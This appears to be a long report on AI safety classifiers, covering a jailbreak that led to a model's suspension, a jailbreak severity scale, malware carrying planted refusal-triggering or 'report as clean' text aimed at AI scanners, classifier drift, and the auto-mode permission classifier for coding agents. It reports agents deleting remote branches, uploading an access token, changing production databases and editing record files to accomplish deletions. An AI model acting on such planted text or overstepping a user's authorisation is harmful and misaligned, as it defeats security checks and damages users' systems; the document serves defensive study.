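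Researchers at Amazon then reported their bypass, which had led Fable 5 to find several software flaws and show how to exploit one of them. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and hosts its models. Tech Times' *Amazon Triggered Claude Fable 5 Shutdown* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, personally alerted the US Treasury Secretary.

On Friday, 12 June, the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals inside or outside the United States from using either model. The order took effect immediately and covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

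Anthropic objected that the letter gave no details of the security concern. It said that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a model used by hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases across the industry. It accepted, however, that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent legal process. The government's caution is easier to understand given what anyone could have known that Friday. The model had been public for three days, its underlying hacking ability was exceptional, and it would take time to find out how far the bypass extended.

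Testing over the next two weeks showed that weaker models could do everything Fable 5 had done in the report. This supported Anthropic's view that the bypass had reached only into the safety margin.

Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier to block the technique. The government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. The Commerce Department then lifted the controls on both models, and access began to return on 1 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*). Fable 5 had been unavailable for almost three weeks. According to Anthropic, government researchers who tested the old and new safeguards agreed that both were extremely strong.

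The new classifier blocks the technique "in over 99% of cases", a figure that also led trade press coverage such as Poireault's (2026) *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. That figure covers one known method, as Cylance's patch did, and does not show how the classifier would perform against the next one. The classifier also flagged more harmless programming work. Since other models offered the same help, it probably did more to settle the dispute than to prevent attacks.

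### A severity scale for jailbreaks

The dispute lasted as long as it did partly because nobody had an agreed way to say how bad a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with partners that include Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The score depends on four axes:

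| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Weaker models can already do the same | It greatly speeds up the work of experts |
| Breadth | How many different attack tasks it works for | It works on a single flaw | It works across many targets and techniques |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
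| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | A trusted researcher has kept it confidential | It is already public |

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise, the sum of the scores on the four axes gives a provisional level. Reviewers can raise that level but not lower it. They might raise it if a narrow jailbreak reveals a critical flaw in widely used software, or if the developer has no quick way to fix the problem. For the most severe class, Anthropic says it will begin temporary countermeasures as soon as it confirms the severity.

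By Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, the technique added little or no capability, so it would rank at or near the bottom of the scale. The scale would have given the company and the government a common way to discuss the capability gain, but they would still have had to run the tests on other models first.

Parts of the draft are debatable. Because the axis scores are added, high and low scores can offset each other, so a hard-to-use jailbreak with grave consequences might get a middling total until someone decided to raise it. On capability gain, Anthropic gives the most weight to help for experts, although a novice who gets a working attack can also do serious damage. Discoverability can change overnight if someone publishes a jailbreak, which makes it more severe. A developer that scores jailbreaks of its own model has an interest in low scores, which is a good reason to let outsiders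 repeat the assessment.

### Malware that provokes refusals

Security teams increasingly use AI models to examine suspicious code, and some attackers have started to exploit the models' safeguards. In August 2026, researchers at the antivirus company ESET described a malicious script that UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, used in an attack on a target in Ukraine. The group had added a comment asking for help with something that AI models reliably refuse. The comment has no effect when the script runs, and was apparently meant to make an AI scanner refuse to continue before it reached the malicious part.

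WeLiveSecurity's *GuardBreaker* takes its title from ESET's name for the technique, which it treats as a simple form of prompt injection, where text in the material a model reads influences what the model does. It also mentions malicious software packages in which other researchers found planted text, some meant to trigger refusals and some instructing the model to report the package as clean.

ESET does not report whether the comment ever stopped a scanner, so the comment is better evidence that the group expected its victims to use AI analysis than that the tactic works. The tactic still matters because it uses a false alarm to cause a miss. The safeguard wrongly treats the analyst's request as dangerous, the analysis stops, and the malware may go unexamined. Hugging Face had the same problem, though nobody had planned it, when commercial models refused to analyse its log of an attack.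 A classifier with a wide safety margin gives an attacker more ways to provoke such a refusal.

The harm this does depends on how the scanner handles the file after the model refuses. If it treats the file as clean, the attacker has succeeded, but if it passes the file to a sandbox or a human analyst, the planted text may have gained the attacker nothing. Juraj Janosik of ESET, quoted by Markovic (2026) in *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware*, recommends backing up AI analysis with other methods, some of which he considers cheaper and more reliable. ESET sells such products, but its advice is consistent with the experiments on layered scanners.

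### If attackers switch to open-weight models

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer. An attacker who does this has no developer's classifier to get past, no account to lose and no record of failed attempts to worry about, and so regains the privacy that malware authors have when they test their code against a scanner. Critics of strict safeguards argue that attackers will use these models while honest users of hosted models put up with the false alarms.

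Hugging Face's quick switch to an open-weight model gives this argument some support, because a criminal with enough computing power could switch just as easily. However, analysing a log is a different task from breaking into a network.

Defenders of safeguards reply that a block can be worthwhile without stopping every attacker, because it can force an attacker to use a weaker model, spend more time or take a greater risk of being noticed. GTG-1002, the group behind the espionage campaign that Anthropic uncovered in 2025, used Claude even though open-weight models were available. It had to disguise its work and eventually lost its accounts. This suggests at least one well-funded group thought a hosted model was worth the trouble. But developers learn only about attackers who use their services, so we can infer little from the known cases about how many have already moved elsewhere.

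The reply is most convincing when the hosted model can do something that no open-weight model can. This advantage is temporary because open-weight models also improve, but the delay can be valuable if defenders use it. Anthropic first gave Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work, which let them look for flaws with a stronger model than most attackers had. Once an open-weight model can find the same flaws, the block on the hosted model no longer delays attackers, but it still causes false alarms.

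## Keeping the classifier accurate as the world changes

A classifier learns from past cases, so it becomes less accurate as new cases stop resembling them. This can happen even if no attacker is trying to fool it. Security researchers call this concept drift, a term they use for several kinds of change that need different fixes.

### Three kinds of change

The harmful cases can change. Criminals release new malware families and alter old ones to hide familiar traits. For an AI developer, the equivalent might be a new jailbreak that spreads among users.

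The harmless cases can change too. When a new version of Android adds functions, ordinary apps start to use them, but the training data of an older detector contains no clean apps that do. Programmers likewise ask AI models about new features of common tools, as Helton did in a question about Git hooks that a classifier blocked.

Finally, the same case can be judged differently as time passes. Malwarebytes began labeling Enigma's programs "potentially unwanted" in 2016 because it had widened its criteria. Anthropic uses the Log4Shell flaw as an AI example. A model that found the flaw in December 2021 would have given an attacker serious help, but one that finds it today adds nothing.

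Training labels can go out of date in the same way. An example that staff correctly labelled "block" in June may deserve "allow" by December, and a developer that retrains on the old label teaches the classifier an outdated rule. The correct label may also change for one request but not for a related one. After a flaw becomes public, finding it again is harmless, but an exploit for it still threatens every unpatched system.

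*Transcending Transcend* (Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2020) describes drift in terms of probability. Let x be what the classifier measures about a case and y its correct label. P(x) changes when some features become more or less common, and P(y) changes when the share of harmful cases does. P(y | x) changes when the same measurements call for a different label. Strictly, only the last is concept drift, but it is hard to tell how much each change contributes to a classifier's errors.

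### How quickly detectors age

For *LAMDA*, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) collected just over a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, leaving out 2015. They trained several detectors on apps from 2013 and 2014 and never updated them. The table shows the results for LightGBM, a widely used method based on decision trees.

| Test apps | F1 | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
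| Last months of 2013 and 2014 | 0.97 | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 2016–2017 | 0.59 | 50.5% | 1.9% |
| 2018–2025 | 0.47 | 64.1% | 1.3% |

Nearly all the decline came from missed malware, while false alarms became slightly rarer. A vendor could easily overlook it, because customers complain about false alarms but often don't know when malware has been missed.

F1 fell sharply in 2017, recovered somewhat from 2019 to 2022, and fell again in 2024. Haque and colleagues take the falls as signs of strong drift, but they had trouble finding enough malware from 2017, 2023 and 2024. A smaller share of malware lowers F1 even without drift, so the miss rate is better evidence of drift.

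Evidence about an app's behaviour can go out of date as badly as evidence about its files, even though malware still has to do something harmful. *McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 858,859 apps, with features from each app's files, from sandbox runs and from the way its functions call one another. Over the longest time gap, LightGBM's F1 fell from 0.92 to 0.36 with file features and from 0.85 to 0.25 with sandbox features. The best combination of the three kinds of evidence scored 0.48 over that gap, but the researchers chose it after seeing the results, which a vendor could not do in advance. Combining evidence did not help LightGBM over the shorter gap.

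Classifiers that detect jailbreaks also become less accurate over time. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) covers 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. The decline was much smaller than in the Android studies, but it happened in less than a year.

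### Retraining on a schedule

The simplest remedy is to retrain regularly:

1. The developer collects the cases that have arrived since the last update.
2. Analysts or other detectors label them.
3. The developer trains a new model from scratch on all the data, or continues training the old model on the new cases.
4. The developer tests the result on recent cases that were not in the training data, then puts it into use.

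Kan and colleagues retrained their two Android detectors every month on all the apps that had arrived. Over four years, this raised Drebin's AUT, their measure of performance over time, from 0.50 to 0.79, and DeepDrebin's from 0.49 to 0.82. But the retraining required labels for 201,490 apps, or about 140 a day, well above the 80 a day that an average company can reportedly label by hand.

In *Temporal Analysis of Distribution Shifts in Malware Classification for Digital Forensics*, Zola, Bruse and Galar (2023) saw clear drops in performance even in models with larger training sets. They suggest that training on fewer but recent files and retraining after a few months may work better. The risk is that the model stops detecting older malware, which criminals can still use. An AI developer that trained a classifier only on recent jailbreaks would face the same risk.

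A classifier can also learn from its own labels. Piet and colleagues retrained their jailbreak detector this way every week, using no human labels after the first month. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, this reduced the miss rate from 4% to 0.3%, and it worked as well as retraining with human labels for every prompt.

This worked because most jailbreaks changed gradually, so the detector could recognise each new version from the last. It would fail on a completely new kind of jailbreak. Piet and colleagues therefore built a second system that extracts the suspected jailbreak from a prompt and tests whether it makes a model answer other questions known to be harmful. This system missed more jailbreaks overall than the first detector but caught some new kinds that the first one missed.

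The study also assumed that attackers do not adapt to the detector and that the correct label for a prompt never changes. The second assumption is reasonable for jailbreaks but not for requests to find software flaws. A classifier retrained on its own predictions could not learn that a flaw it once treated as dangerous had become common knowledge.

### Choosing which cases to label

Active learning reduces the cost of labelling by sending people only the cases that should teach the model the most. *Trident* (2026) calls it the predominant technique against drift in malware detection. A common version works like this:

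1. The current model scores all the new cases.
2. The developer picks out those the model is least sure about.
3. Experts label them.
4. The developer adds them to the training data, retrains, and repeats the process in the next period.

Kan and colleagues compared this with other remedies on the same four years of Android apps:

| Method | Apps labelled | Apps set aside (Drebin / DeepDrebin) | AUT (Drebin / DeepDrebin) |
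|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 0 | 0 | 0.50 / 0.49 |
| Active learning, 1% of apps each month | 1,993 | 0 | 0.63 / 0.65 |
| Active learning, 5% | 10,052 | 0 | 0.70 / 0.71 |
| Active learning, 25% | 50,355 | 0 | 0.76 / 0.79 |
| Monthly retraining on everything | 201,490 | 0 | 0.79 / 0.82 |
| Rejection | 0 | 29,391 / 35,127 | 0.54 / 0.61 |

Active learning achieved nearly half the improvement of full retraining with 1% of the labels. That is about 42 labels a month, which a small team could manage.

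An earlier study, *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection* (Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2015), found a similar pattern for Windows programs. The researchers used 1.1 million files submitted to VirusTotal over two and a half years and retrained a detector every week. At a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, the detector caught 72% of malware without expert help, 77% with ten expert reviews a day and 89% with 80. The researchers simulated the experts using antivirus verdicts from at least eight months after each file first appeared. When the simulated experts missed 10% of malware and wrongly flagged 5% of clean files, the detector still caught 82% of malware with 80 reviews a day.

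Miller and colleagues sent their reviewers files that neither the antivirus products nor their own model had flagged, starting with those the model rated most suspicious. This gave a detection rate 17 percentage points higher than sending the files the model was least sure about.

An AI developer could use the same approach on requests that its classifier allowed. But a reviewer cannot take apart a request for a network scanner to find out whether it is malicious. More expert time will help with requests that experts can judge, but much less with those where the judgment depends on who is asking.

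### Withholding a verdict

With rejection, a detector declines to judge cases that look too unfamiliar and sets them aside for further analysis. Transcend, a system from 2017, introduced a way of doing this for malware, and Barbero and colleagues developed it into a faster successor, Transcendent:

1. The detector gives a new app a provisional label, such as "clean".
2. Transcendent calculates how unusual the app is for that label. For Drebin, it treats an app as more unusual the closer it lies to the boundary between clean and malicious.
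3. It compares the app with known examples that have the same label:

   p = number of known examples at least as unusual as the new app / number of known examples

4. If p is below a threshold set for that label, Transcendent rejects the verdict.

If the detector calls an app clean, but only 12 of 1,000 known clean apps are at least as unusual, the app's p-value is 0.012. That is below a threshold of 0.05, so the app goes to an analyst.

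Barbero and colleagues trained the Drebin detector on apps from 2014 and tested it on apps from the next four years. With two of the three versions of Transcendent, F1 on the apps it did not reject stayed above 0.8 for two years, which doubled the detector's useful life. Transcendent rejected about 26 apps a day on average. Using Drebin's own probabilities to decide which apps to reject helped only slightly in the first year and became erratic later.

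They also report that Drebin would have misclassified every app rejected with those two versions. Their evidence is an F1 score of zero on the rejected apps, which shows only that Drebin would have missed all the malware among them, because F1 does not count clean apps classified correctly. In the later test by Kan and colleagues, Transcendent rejected 29,391 apps, but Drebin without rejection made only about 16,500 errors, so many of the rejections were probably false alarms about drift.

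Rejection also improved Drebin much less in that later test, although the apps came from the same archive and the same years. Even this modest score makes rejection look somewhat better than it is, because it excludes the rejected apps. Someone still has to examine those apps, and the zero in the table's labelling column does not count that work.

Attackers can target the drift detector as well. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) simulated a company whose analysts inspect the 500 most unfamiliar files in a month, about 8% of the files in the Windows test. To succeed, malware had to fool the classifier and stay out of those 500.

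CADE measures how far a file lies from the centre of each known group. Heavier changes to the malware eventually became less successful against it because they made the malware look unfamiliar. Transcendent, however, treated some heavily changed files as familiar because they lay far from the boundary between clean and malicious. Yang and colleagues also found that planting more misleading files in the training data could make an attack less successful. A drift detector can therefore make evasion harder, but how much harder depends on what it counts as unfamiliar.

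Rejection is awkward for an AI service because a user cannot wait days for an analyst to judge a request. The developer has to allow it, block it or send it to a less capable model. The last option is closest to rejection, since the user still gets an answer and the developer can examine the request later.

### When the true label comes late

All these methods eventually need correct labels, but the newest cases are the hardest to label. Miller and colleagues cite a study in which antivirus products detected 66% of malware within a day and 93% within a month. According to *Machine Learning (In) Security* (2020), a reliable label can take from ten days to more than two years.

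Researchers who ignore this delay overestimate how well their detectors work. Miller and colleagues kept the files in the correct time order, but measured detection still rose from 72% to 91% when they trained on labels that became available only months later. A detector in real use would not have had those labels yet.

Retraining early on doubtful labels can also do harm. *SEED* (2026) describes a detector that repeatedly trains on a store of older examples, so a wrong label in the store does repeated damage. The paper therefore tests holding new files back for one, three or 11 months, but this means the detector learns about new malware later.

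Botacin and Gomes, in *Towards more realistic evaluations*, measured the cost of waiting by counting a missed file again for every period in which it stays undetected:

exposure = Σ FN(s, d), summed over all files s and periods d

Here FN(s, d) is 1 if the detector misses file s in period d, and 0 otherwise. A file that goes undetected for 30 periods adds 30 to the total. In the simulation, retraining whenever a monitor reported drift cut exposure by about half. When correct labels were delayed by about a third of the test's length, exposure was 50% higher than with immediate labels. With longer delays, retraining no longer helped. Provisional labels from a second classifier offset much of the effect of a short delay but less of the effect of a long one.

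The delay is worse for code requests because the developer rarely sees how anyone used the code and may never learn the true label. If a user says that a password-testing tool is for their own network, the developer may learn otherwise only if a victim or an investigator traces an attack back to the account. Until then, allowing the request looks correct, and retraining on it teaches the classifier to allow similar requests.

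Blocking a request creates a different gap in the evidence, because nobody can observe what the user would have done with the answer. Appeals reveal some false alarms, but probably not a representative sample, since many users will reword the request or leave instead of appealing.

### How misuse of Claude has changed

Investigations of actual attacks can supply some of the missing labels. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In most of the cyber cases, the attackers used AI to carry out or coordinate the work instead of just asking it questions, though people still chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data.

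Anthropic described this way of working in November 2025, in its report on the GTG-1002 espionage campaign. By September 2026 it had found the same approach among every type of attacker it investigated, including financially motivated criminals and a hacktivist using stolen access keys. A classifier that treated technical sophistication as a sign of a state-backed group would now be out of date, because one person can run an operation that recently needed a skilled team.

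One of the groups, GTG-20006, targeted more than 20 organisations for Russian espionage, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Its AI agents checked whether security products detected its malware and, if so, rebuilt it until it went undetected. Anthropic says such attackers could, at least in theory, get around detections faster than defenders can write them. A label that reaches an antivirus company after a month may then describe a version the attackers have already replaced.

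Another case gives a reason to rely less on who holds an account when judging intent. Criminals whom Anthropic suspects of links to the ShinyHunters extortion group stole a company's AI access key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations, so their requests came from an account whose good history was the victim's.

Anthropic selected these cases because they were notable, not because they were typical, so they cannot show how common each kind of misuse has become. They also include only attackers the company caught. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos and points to their stronger safeguards. That may be the reason, but the company could also have missed some attackers.

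### Revising Fable 5's biology classifier

The best-documented revision of a safety classifier after release is the August 2026 update to Fable 5's biology classifier, which originally blocked almost all biology queries. Anthropic rewrote the rules, retrained the classifier, and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment on the changes. It also checked that the new classifier still generally blocked harmful and dual-use research.

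Anthropic expected users to notice the difference when they asked about symptoms, laboratory results or biology lessons. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5.

Anthropic reported about 85% fewer biology fallbacks after the change. It did not report the classifier's miss rate before or after, so outsiders cannot tell whether the classifier also lets more harmful requests through.

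This revision corrected a deliberately broad rule rather than responding to drift, but the same procedure could deal with some kinds of drift. If a software flaw becomes common knowledge, developers can rewrite the rule and generate new examples without waiting for the true labels of old requests. Antivirus companies have no equally quick way to relabel millions of files. But developers can write rules only for dangers they know about, so they still need investigations and expert review to find new dangers.

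### What developers could publish

No developer seems to have published a measurement of how a code-request classifier's accuracy changes over time. The jailbreak study by Piet and colleagues is the closest equivalent, but detecting a jailbreak is different from predicting whether someone will misuse the code they ask for. Anthropic's reported reductions in blocks compare one version with another, so they don't show how either version's accuracy changed while it was in use.

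Every month, a developer could publish the classifier's recall and false-alarm rates on a fixed set of labelled requests and on a new labelled set containing only that month's requests. If the classifier still caught 95% of harmful requests in the fixed set but only 80% in the new one, the requests had probably changed. If its score on the fixed set fell after an update, the update probably caused the drop. Experts would also have to review the fixed set's labels periodically, because the meaning of some requests may have changed.

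It would also help to know how old the labels were, how many changed on a second review, and how long the developer took to respond to each new form of misuse. Detailed results could show attackers where a classifier is weak. To reduce that risk, a developer could publish only totals for broad categories, or publish the details after replacing the version it tested.

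## Judging the actions of coding agents

A coding agent can do serious damage without writing any malicious code. It uses the same commands as the programmer it works for, including those that delete files, restart services or send code to a shared repository. A command can be routine in one situation and destructive in another. Security products that monitor computers have a similar problem when attackers use the victim's own software.

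### Attackers who use ordinary tools

Windows comes with many programs for administrators and developers. One manages security certificates but can also download files, and another builds software but can also run an attacker's code. An attacker who has broken into a computer can use these programs and may never put a malicious file on it. Security researchers call this "living off the land". A scanner that checks files then finds only legitimate programs, often with valid signatures.

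Ongun, Tian and colleagues (2021), in *Living-Off-The-Land Command Detection Using Active Learning*, say that hand-written rules for detecting living-off-the-land commands usually raise many false alarms, because administrators use the same tools as attackers. They trained a model on commands from computers running Microsoft's commercial security product, with labels from professional analysts. They paired each command with the one that had started it, since the pair can be more informative than either command alone. The model reached an average F1 score of 0.96. They did not use longer sequences of commands, which would have required more storage and computation.

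*Democratizing ML for Enterprise Security* (2025) describes a system that generates training data containing both malicious and ordinary uses of the same Windows programs. A detector trained on this data cannot do well just by learning which programs attackers tend to use.

*Joint Guidance Identifying and Mitigating LOTL* (2024), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partners in five countries, reports that defenders rarely noticed when CISA's own test attackers used such tools. Some organisations had no record of what normal activity looked like, and others had more alerts than analysts could work through, many of them about automated maintenance. The guidance also warns against rules that let everyone use an administrative tool simply because it is legitimate.

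Users of coding agents write similar rules. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules allowed any Python program to run, and a Python program can do almost anything the user can. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of OpenAI's staff had done the same with Codex.

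### Did the user authorise it?

When a security product detects an odd command, it has to check whether an intruder typed it. The user of a coding agent is usually honest, so the classifier instead has to check whether the user authorised what the agent is about to do.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. The agent may be overeager, trying to help but going further than the user would approve. It may make an honest mistake, such as assuming a shared system is a test copy. Someone may have planted instructions in a file or web page that the agent reads. Or the model may be pursuing its own goal, which Anthropic said it was not seeing in practice at the time.

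Anthropic keeps an internal log of incidents involving coding agents. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work on the same code) from a remote repository. Another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to change the structure of a production database, which a live service depends on. An intruder might have run the same commands, but these agents were trying to do their jobs.

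Unlike a product that monitors administrators, the classifier can read what the user asked for, but users often leave out details that matter. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, wrote 2,208 instructions for 69 kinds of maintenance task, varying how clearly each one stated the action, the target and the possible consequences. They gave them to five combinations of agent and model with approvals switched off. In 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which an agent acted, depending on the combination, it changed the wrong thing or did more than the task required. Hints that the action would affect a shared production system barely made the agents more cautious.

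### Approval fatigue

A coding agent can find out whether a user authorises an action by asking. Claude Code originally asked before running commands or changing files, and Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users approved 93% of these requests. By August the figure was 97%.

Most of the permission requests were probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. But users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, so they were willing to say no when they stopped to read. A plan also contains more to disagree with than a single command. Axelsson's warning about alarms that are nearly always false seems to apply to permission requests too.

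A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. Even a classifier that misses some dangerous actions can make people who use this mode safer, but someone who reads every permission request carefully may be worse off with it.

### How auto mode works

Anthropic introduced auto mode on 24 March 2026. It replaces most permission requests with three tiers of automatic decisions:

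1. Tools that only read or search files run without a check. So do commands covered by a user's own narrow rules, such as one that allows a code formatter. Auto mode ignores broad rules, including those that allow any Python program.
2. The agent can edit files inside the project without a check, because programmers can normally review and undo these changes with version control.
3. Everything else goes to a classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

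The classifier, which originally ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, meaning the commands and other actions the agent proposes. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision, and withholds the output of earlier commands because it might contain an attacker's instructions.

Because the classifier doesn't see all the text, it cannot determine whether an agent looked up the right job or guessed if the agent tries to cancel one that the user never named. Anthropic tried including the missing text, but the classifier did worse on overeager actions. When given only the tool calls, the classifier had fewer misses but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

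Like Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, auto mode checks in two stages, but in auto mode both stages use the same model and nearly the same instructions. The first stage outputs only yes or no and is instructed to block if in doubt. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the action before deciding.

The instructions include more than 20 rules about what to block, such as mass deletion of cloud storage, disabling logs and sending code straight to a project's main branch. They make a few exceptions, such as installing software packages that the project already lists. The classifier also has to treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. For example, a user who asks "can we fix this?" has not given permission to fix it.

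When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach without working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode stops the agent and asks the user, or ends the session if the agent is running unattended.

### The results from March

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions:

| | 10,000 real actions by staff's agents | 52 real overeager actions | 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data |
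|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% false alarms | 6.6% misses | 1.8% misses |
| Both stages | 0.4% false alarms | 17% misses | 5.7% misses |

The second stage removed about 95% of the false alarms but let through more of the dangerous actions. If nearly all of the 10,000 actions were harmless, it cut false alarms from about 850 to about 40.

The 17% miss rate is quite uncertain because it comes from so few cases. It corresponds to nine misses out of 52, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The true rate could therefore be as low as one in 11 or as high as nearly one in three. (The first stage's 6.6% would be 3.4 actions out of 52, so Anthropic presumably averaged several runs.)

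There are also reasons to think the classifier would do worse on new cases. Anthropic used the same 52 actions to tune the first stage. It had found these actions because an employee refused them or a later review flagged them, so the test left out overeager actions that nobody noticed.

The false-alarm rate is low, but an agent can take hundreds of actions in a session. If each of 200 checks on harmless actions independently has a 0.4% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is:

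1 − 0.996^200 = 0.55, or 55%

An agent often repeats similar commands, so the checks in a real session are not independent, and false alarms would tend to cluster in fewer sessions. Anthropic says a false alarm usually leads to one retry, because the agent can look for another way to do the task.

The base rate of dangerous actions matters here too, but Anthropic does not give it. With a miss rate of 17% and a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, half of the blocks would be correct if about one action in 200 were dangerous. If dangerous actions are rarer than that, most blocks are false alarms.

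### Errors about consent

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had approved the action. In one example, the user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed change to shared code). The agent then tried a force-push, which can overwrite the repository's history. The user had asked for tidying but had not mentioned anything so drastic. In other cases, the classifier treated the user's approval of one action as permission for a similar one later.

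The two-stage design helps explain these errors. The second stage sees only the actions that the first has flagged, so it can add misses only by clearing harmful ones. Going by the published rates, more than half of the nine misses must have arisen this way. The reasoning that helps the second stage recognise harmless actions can also produce a justification for clearing a harmful one.

A rule that prevents this is hard to write. If the classifier required users to name every action, it would block much of what they wanted, but if it accepted any related request as permission, it would let the agent decide how far to go. Anthropic tried changing the classifier's instructions but found no fix that did more good than harm.

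Consent was also an issue in Zango's dispute with Kaspersky over adware, but Zango could at least point to an agreement about a particular program. A user who tells an agent to tidy up may not have thought about what that includes, so the classifier may have no clear answer to find about whether the user consented to a particular action.

### An independent stress test

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, April 2026) was the first published independent test of auto mode. It used 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks of four kinds: deleting old branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services and deleting stored files. A typical request was to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" when the system also contained jobs with similar numbers or other owners.

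For each task, the researchers listed the items that the agent was allowed to change. They counted an action as unsafe if it affected anything else. The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that would change something:

| Actions | Unsafe actions allowed | Miss rate | Safe actions blocked | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 115 of 142 | 81.0% | 22 of 111 | 19.8% |
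| The 160 that reached the classifier | 64 of 91 | 70.3% | 22 of 69 | 31.9% |
| The 93 file edits inside the project | 51 of 51 | 100% | 0 of 42 | 0% |

Auto mode allowed every file edit in the last row because its second tier does not check them. Skipping the check is reasonable for source code, but the test projects also contained files that recorded which jobs, services and stored objects existed. When the agent could not find the usual command for deleting an object, it often edited the record instead, which had the same effect. Ji and colleagues don't regard this as deliberate evasion, since the agent was using the most convenient tool it had.

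Tasks that involved deleting stored files had a large influence on the total. They accounted for 84 of the 142 unsafe actions, and auto mode missed 78 of those 84 (93%). It missed 37 of the 58 unsafe actions (64%) in the other three kinds of task combined.

Several differences explain why these rates are so much higher than Anthropic's 17%:

- Anthropic's 52 cases were real actions that someone had noticed were wrong. Ji and colleagues put permitted and forbidden targets next to each other, so many of the unsafe actions looked almost the same as the safe ones.
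- The 81% includes file edits that the classifier never received. The fairer comparison for the classifier itself is 70.3%.
- To tell whose job an agent was cancelling, the classifier would often have needed the output of an earlier command, which Anthropic had removed.

Ji and colleagues therefore say that their result does not contradict Anthropic's. Theirs comes from a hard test of one kind of error, and neither figure is a general miss rate for auto mode.

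The classifier also seemed to react more to the number of items affected than to whether the user had authorised each one. It was more likely to block an agent from deleting many branches at once than from deleting one wrong branch. When the tasks involved production systems, it caught somewhat more unsafe actions, but its false-alarm rate rose from 9.2% to 34.8%.

The agent completed 32.8% of all tasks safely with auto mode and 29.7% with no permission checks. Nearly all the improvement came from tasks that involved restarting services, where the safe completion rate rose from 43.8% to 59.4%. Claude Opus, an AI model, judged the individual actions. A person checked 50 of its verdicts and agreed with 44. Ji and colleagues calculated that reversing the other six would change the overall miss rate by less than 1.5 percentage points.

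### Effects that the command does not reveal

Some commands are impossible to judge from their text. Programmers often type "make clean" to delete temporary files, but the project's settings determine which files it deletes. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the same command removes temporary files from one project and the source code from another.

They tested this with 102 tasks in which a project's tool secretly deleted or overwrote an important file. Each had a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. They then tried giving an AI approver different kinds of evidence:

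| What the approver received | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, with a prediction of the command's effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, with a record of the actual effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The researchers first ran each command in a sandbox to record its actual effects, much as antivirus companies do with suspicious files. If the approver blocked the command, the system restored the earlier state. When the approver saw only the conversation, it could reduce harm by flagging commands readily, but it also flagged most of the safe twins. With the record of effects, it could tell the harmful commands from their safe twins.

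Wu and colleagues also ran auto mode on these tasks, and 62.7% of the dangerous ones ended in harm. Replacing its classifier with their own system reduced this to 6.9%. They had built the tasks to expose this weakness, so the difference was smaller on SABER, a set of 682 tasks by other researchers, where the rate of harm fell from 14.8% to 10.0%. Both the agent and the classifier in these runs used models from companies other than Anthropic, so the results are evidence about auto mode's design, but not about how well it works with Anthropic's models.

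A program may behave differently outside the sandbox, as malware can. The sandbox also cannot undo a message once it has left the computer, so Wu and colleagues switched off its network access. Even a full record of the program's effects doesn't show whether the user wanted them.

### The August evidence

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans from 14 August 2026. It published four kinds of evidence for the change, three of which involved outside companies:

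| Test | Who ran it | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Planted dangerous commands | A research vendor hired by Anthropic | People caught 13.6%, auto mode 89% |
| Synthetic attacks | Apollo Research, an AI safety company, in a joint pilot | Miss rate fell from 12% to 7% |
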